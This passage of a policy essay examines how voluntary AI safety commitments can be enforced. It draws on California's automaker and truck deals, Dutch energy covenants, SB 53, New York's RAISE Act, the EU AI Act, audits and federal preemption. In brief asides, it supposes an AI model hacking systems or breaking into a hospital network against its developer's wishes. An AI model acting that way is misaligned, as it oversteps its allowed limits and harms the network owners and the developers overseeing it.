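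The companies wanted certainty, because if California won its lawsuit over the waiver, they would have to meet one standard in California and the 13 states that had copied it, and a weaker one everywhere else. The compromise let them design cars for the whole country. According to the National Law Review's *Major Automakers Finalize “Framework Agreements on Clean Cars” with California* (2020), it required emissions to fall by about 4 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent under President Obama's rules and 1.5 per cent under Trump's.

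BMW's contract, the California Air Resources Board's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), is 48 pages long, while the White House accord is about one page. BMW's contract sets an emissions target for each size of car. For the smallest, the target falls from 157 grams per mile in model year 2021 to 130 in 2026, or 3.7 per cent a year. If BMW misses its targets and cannot make up the difference with credits, it must propose a plan to offset the extra emissions, for example by paying into a trust fund. If the plan is inadequate, the regulator can write one itself, and a court can enforce it. BMW must also hand over records within 21 days of a request.

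Other clauses protect the contract from politics. The contract binds the successors of both sides, and neither side can change it alone, with a few listed exceptions. BMW promised not to challenge California's standards or help the federal government defend its weaker ones. In return, California agreed to enforce the contract against BMW instead of its regulations. Other states made the same concession, including Maryland in a formal directive (Maryland Department of the Environment, 2020). If California gave a competitor better terms, BMW could claim them too or leave the agreement, which made it harder for the regulator to favour one company.

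The Trump administration tried to break up California's emissions deal with automakers. Reuters' *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers* (2020) reported that the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation a month after the 2019 announcement, then closed it without action. President Biden's EPA restored California's Clean Air Act waiver. In June 2025, Congress and Trump cancelled several newer waivers, and California and ten other states sued the same day, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

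The contracts seem to have survived this. In August 2025, Alvarez & Marsal's *Trump Slashes Emissions Policies. For 6 Automakers, California Still Makes the Rules* counted six car makers that were still committed. The sixth, Stellantis, signed in 2024. The car news site Mopar Insiders reported that 35 per cent of the new vehicles Stellantis sells in California must be zero-emission in model year 2026, rising to 68 per cent by 2030. The state rule behind those figures has been blocked, so the contract now requires more than the law does. Stellantis can ask for easier terms if the contract puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

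The automakers' 2020 contracts with California are weaker evidence than they seem. CarPro's *Six Automakers Still Bound by California Emission Laws* found that only Stellantis and Volvo would confirm that they were complying. BMW's contract was due to end once equally strict national standards applied, and Biden's EPA tightened national standards from model year 2023. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2020 contracts still bound anyone in 2025. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* describes the commitments as consistent with the companies' own production plans, so the companies may have kept their promises mainly because they had little reason to break them.

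### When the truck makers wanted out

Truck makers made a similar promise, which was tested more severely. In 2023, California's regulator announced a Clean Truck Partnership with the largest truck manufacturers and their trade association (California Air Resources Board's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*). The regulator gave the companies more flexibility in meeting its rules, and they promised to meet California's standards even if a court overturned them.

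After Congress cancelled the waivers in 2025, the truck makers no longer wanted to keep that promise. Daimler's American truck business complained that California told them to comply while the federal government told them to disregard the agreement (CCJ's *OEMs win first round of CARB's Clean Truck lawsuit*). Nebraska had already sued them for signing it, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office. On 11 August, four manufacturers sued California to escape the agreement, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The Federal Trade Commission then closed an antitrust investigation of the four after they promised to abandon the partnership and avoid similar ones (Stocktwits' *Daimler, Volvo, Paccar Sue California After Trump Voids State Emissions Waivers*).

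California sued for breach of contract on 27 October. Four days later, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the partnership, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Bloomberg Government's *California Blocked From Enforcing Clean Truck Emissions Deal* (2025) reports that the judge found "serious questions" about whether federal law overrode the partnership. The order was preliminary, but it also stopped the lawsuit. A state that can no longer impose a standard may therefore be unable to enforce a contract containing it.

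The car makers' contracts may have the same weakness, but no court has had to consider it because no car maker has sued to get out. Similarly, if an AI company signed a safety contract with California and Congress then overrode the state's AI laws, the company could argue that the contract was void too. Federal officials could also use antitrust law to press a company to leave its contract. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it closed the truck investigation, now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

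### Energy covenants in the Netherlands

From 1992, the Dutch government signed long-term agreements, or covenants, with about 30 branches of industry that together used some 90 per cent of Dutch industrial energy. The industries promised to become 20 per cent more energy-efficient between 1989 and 2000. Each participating firm drew up an energy-saving plan and reported its progress every year to Novem, a government agency.

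Factories needed environmental permits, and the authorities could put stricter energy requirements in the permit of a firm that stayed out or neglected its plan. Firms that took part got subsidies, technical advice and some assurance that the government would not impose new energy rules on them in the meantime.

Industry beat the target, improving its energy efficiency by about 22 per cent. But firms save energy anyway when they replace old machines. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* (Rietbergen, Farla and Blok, 2002) estimates that between a quarter and a half of the savings came from the covenants and the policies that supported them, or roughly 6 to 11 of the 22 percentage points. The estimate depends on a guess about what firms would have done without the covenants and supporting policies, and it cannot separate the effect of the threat of regulation from that of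 the subsidies.

Even the lower figure is better than what American chemical companies achieved under Responsible Care, where members improved more slowly than non-members. The Dutch firms had a numerical target, an agency that checked their reports and a regulator that could act if they missed it. The White House accord has none of these. On the day he signed it, Trump also said he would not support "guardrails", which removed most of the threat of federal regulation.

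### What state laws now require

State legislatures have supplied some of that threat and have also made several of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
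|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
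| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |

California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

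California's SB 53 strengthens voluntary promises, despite its modest fines, because breaking a published one can be illegal. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so. The state attorney general can act on an incident report, a press investigation or an employee's tip, and is elected by Californians and does not answer to the president.

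The law has limits. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attorney general can also choose not to enforce the law, and one who hopes to become governor may not want to sue a large local employer.

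The fines may be too small to matter to the largest companies. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $100 million in sales. It would rather pay a $1 million fine than wait, even if it were certain to be caught. But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to disclose documents, which could hurt it more than the fine.

### The European AI Act

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries that risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

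The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. In the example above, a one-in-six chance of such a fine would be enough to make the company wait the extra month.

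A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

The Act applies to American companies when they offer their models in Europe, whoever is president. A company could avoid it by keeping a dangerous model out of Europe or using it only inside its American offices. The Commission may also hesitate to punish an American company if Washington objects. Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, so European enforcement could become part of a deal between governments.

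### Suing over false promises

Even without an AI law, the FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company that misleads consumers by advertising safety measures it does not carry out. In some states, customers who lost money can sue too.

Under securities law, shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue a company that misleads investors about something important to the value of its shares. In 2024 the commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. A false claim about the safety of a leading company's main product could cost investors far more than that.

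Both kinds of law work best against specific statements of fact. Courts often dismiss phrases like "we are committed to safety" as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A promise also isn't false merely because the company later changes its mind. To avoid lawsuits, lawyers may advise their clients to make fewer or vaguer promises. A legal duty to publish a framework, as in California, partly prevents this.

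These laws also leave out some of the people a safety failure can harm. An investor can sue when a hidden safety failure lowers the share price, but the owner of a hospital network that an AI model broke into may be neither an investor nor a customer. The owner could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

### Buyers, auditors and employees

A government can write safety terms into its contracts to buy AI. If a company promises to report incidents within three days and takes three weeks, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. The False Claims Act also lets a private person with inside knowledge sue a contractor that knowingly lied to get federal money. The contractor may have to pay three times the government's loss, and the person who sued normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

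A procurement contract covers only what the government buys, and the government can waive its own terms. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a private False Claims Act lawsuit. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a powerful customer may want fewer safety limits than the supplier. Procurement protects a safety commitment better when many agencies use the same standard terms, because a company would then have to persuade all of them not to enforce those terms.

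An outside auditor with a right to publish, such as METR has at Anthropic, can give evidence to officials who have the power to punish a company. An attorney general may not know that a company ignored its own framework until an auditor reports it. This only works if the company cannot end the audit after a bad report. Illinois will require an audit every year, so a company there will be able to replace a critical auditor but not go without one.

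Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a safety commitment. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for such a report.

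Engineers in other jobs have to rely mostly on general whistleblower laws, which usually protect reports of illegal conduct. Breaking the White House accord is not illegal in itself, so an engineer who reveals that the company's promised auditor never received access to the model may have less protection than one who reveals a false statement to customers. Turning the commitment into law would protect people who report that a company has broken it.

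### Promises in a company's charter

A company can also bind itself through its charter and the rules for choosing its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where members of the public cannot sue to enforce that duty, and shareholders normally can only if they own at least 2 per cent of the company.

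Anthropic has added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This gives people who do not profit from a release some power over those who decide on it. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's promises have more force because it needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure in October 2025. These officials supervise charities and can go to court. OpenAI committed to them that a nonprofit foundation would still control the business and that the foundation's safety committee could stop the release of a model. This was also a bargain with one company, but the officials put the terms in writing and their successors will inherit them.

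A charter without such an outsider is easier to change. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission.

### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

The state laws are the strongest support for safety commitments in the United States, so it matters whether the federal government can override (preempt) those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration then looked for other ways to limit state regulation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces its proposal to keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules, although the plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

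In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can override such a law, and a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

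The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado as the test case in October. That dispute began over a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would not necessarily decide whether laws about frontier models survive.

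The administration also published recommendations for Congress in March 2026, in the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the framework would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator, and it has been proposed but not enacted.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer on 4 June. They published a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes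 into law, according to Kelley (*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Unions and consumer groups also opposed it, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). But its audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois and, unlike the accord's, would be based on a federal statute. Whether the exchange would improve safety depends largely on who could enforce the audits. If a single federal agency replaced several state attorneys general, a president could neutralize the law by telling that agency not to enforce it.

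OpenAI proposed a different exchange the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes its idea of "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard. That could preserve most of their content and apply it nationwide. It would still matter whether states could set stricter rules than the national standard.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remained law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Because Trump can still veto bills, the most likely route to a federal law is another deal that exchanges preemption for safety duties. Democrats will control both chambers from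 January, so they will be better placed to insist on strong duties than they were in June.

### Does bargaining lead to law?

The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" to codify their commitments over time. Earlier promises sometimes led to law. Announcing its second group of voluntary commitments in September 2023, the Biden White House called them "an important bridge to government action", in a statement reposted by the Longterm Wiki. Biden's executive order followed within two months and a proposed reporting rule a year later, but Trump's return to office stopped both.

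The safety frameworks took a more durable route, from company policy to law. Anthropic published one in 2023, sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to write them, and California made them compulsory in 2025. By then, several companies were already doing most of what the law required, so they had less reason to fight it and could not easily call it impossible. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some of it by law.

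A company that keeps an expensive promise also has a selfish reason to want a law, because a law would impose the same cost on its competitors. Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay for external audits, while Microsoft and Amazon have not. If the signatories oppose every bill that contains the accord's four layers, it will be reasonable to suspect that they value the accord mainly as a substitute for regulation.

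Bargains can replace law. In a second Dutch covenant, signed in 1999, the most energy-intensive firms promised to be among the most efficient in the world by 2012, and the government promised not to impose further national energy-saving measures on them. Covenants with large Dutch firms continued until 2020. Smaller businesses already had a legal duty to make any energy-saving investment that would pay for itself within five years, but the government did not extend that duty to most of those large firms until 2023.

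These cases differ mainly in whether the bargain left another lawmaker free to act. The companies' promises at Seoul did not stop California from legislating, whereas the Dutch government had given up its freedom to regulate. The accord contains no such concession, so state legislatures can still copy its terms into law. If Congress preempted the states without enacting comparable duties, the accord would replace law, as its critics fear.

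### Who could enforce the accord today?

No law enforces the accord itself, but some laws require part of what the companies promised. They cover the internal controls best and the board committee least. One of the internal controls, the promise that models will not hack other systems "in unintended ways", is particularly hard to enforce under American law. Computer-crime statutes generally require intent, so they are hard to apply when a model breaks into a network against its developer's wishes. The state laws may require the company to report the incident, and the victim can sue for damages.

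The European column looks stronger because the code of practice covers all four layers in some form. But the code applies directly only to models that its signatories offer in Europe.

| Promise in the accord | American law | European law | Can an American official enforce it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on dangerous capabilities and behaviour | California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, in California, but the company chooses most of the controls |
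| Internal team that checks the controls | California requires the framework to describe internal governance, but no separate team | Code of practice provides for internal assurance | Only if the company's own framework promises such a team |
| Independent external auditor | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028; California requires companies to disclose how they use outside evaluators | Code of practice calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | No, unless the company lies about having an auditor |
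| Independent board committee that oversees the rest | No general requirement; OpenAI has made commitments about its safety committee to two attorneys general | Code of practice calls for oversight at board level | Only at OpenAI |
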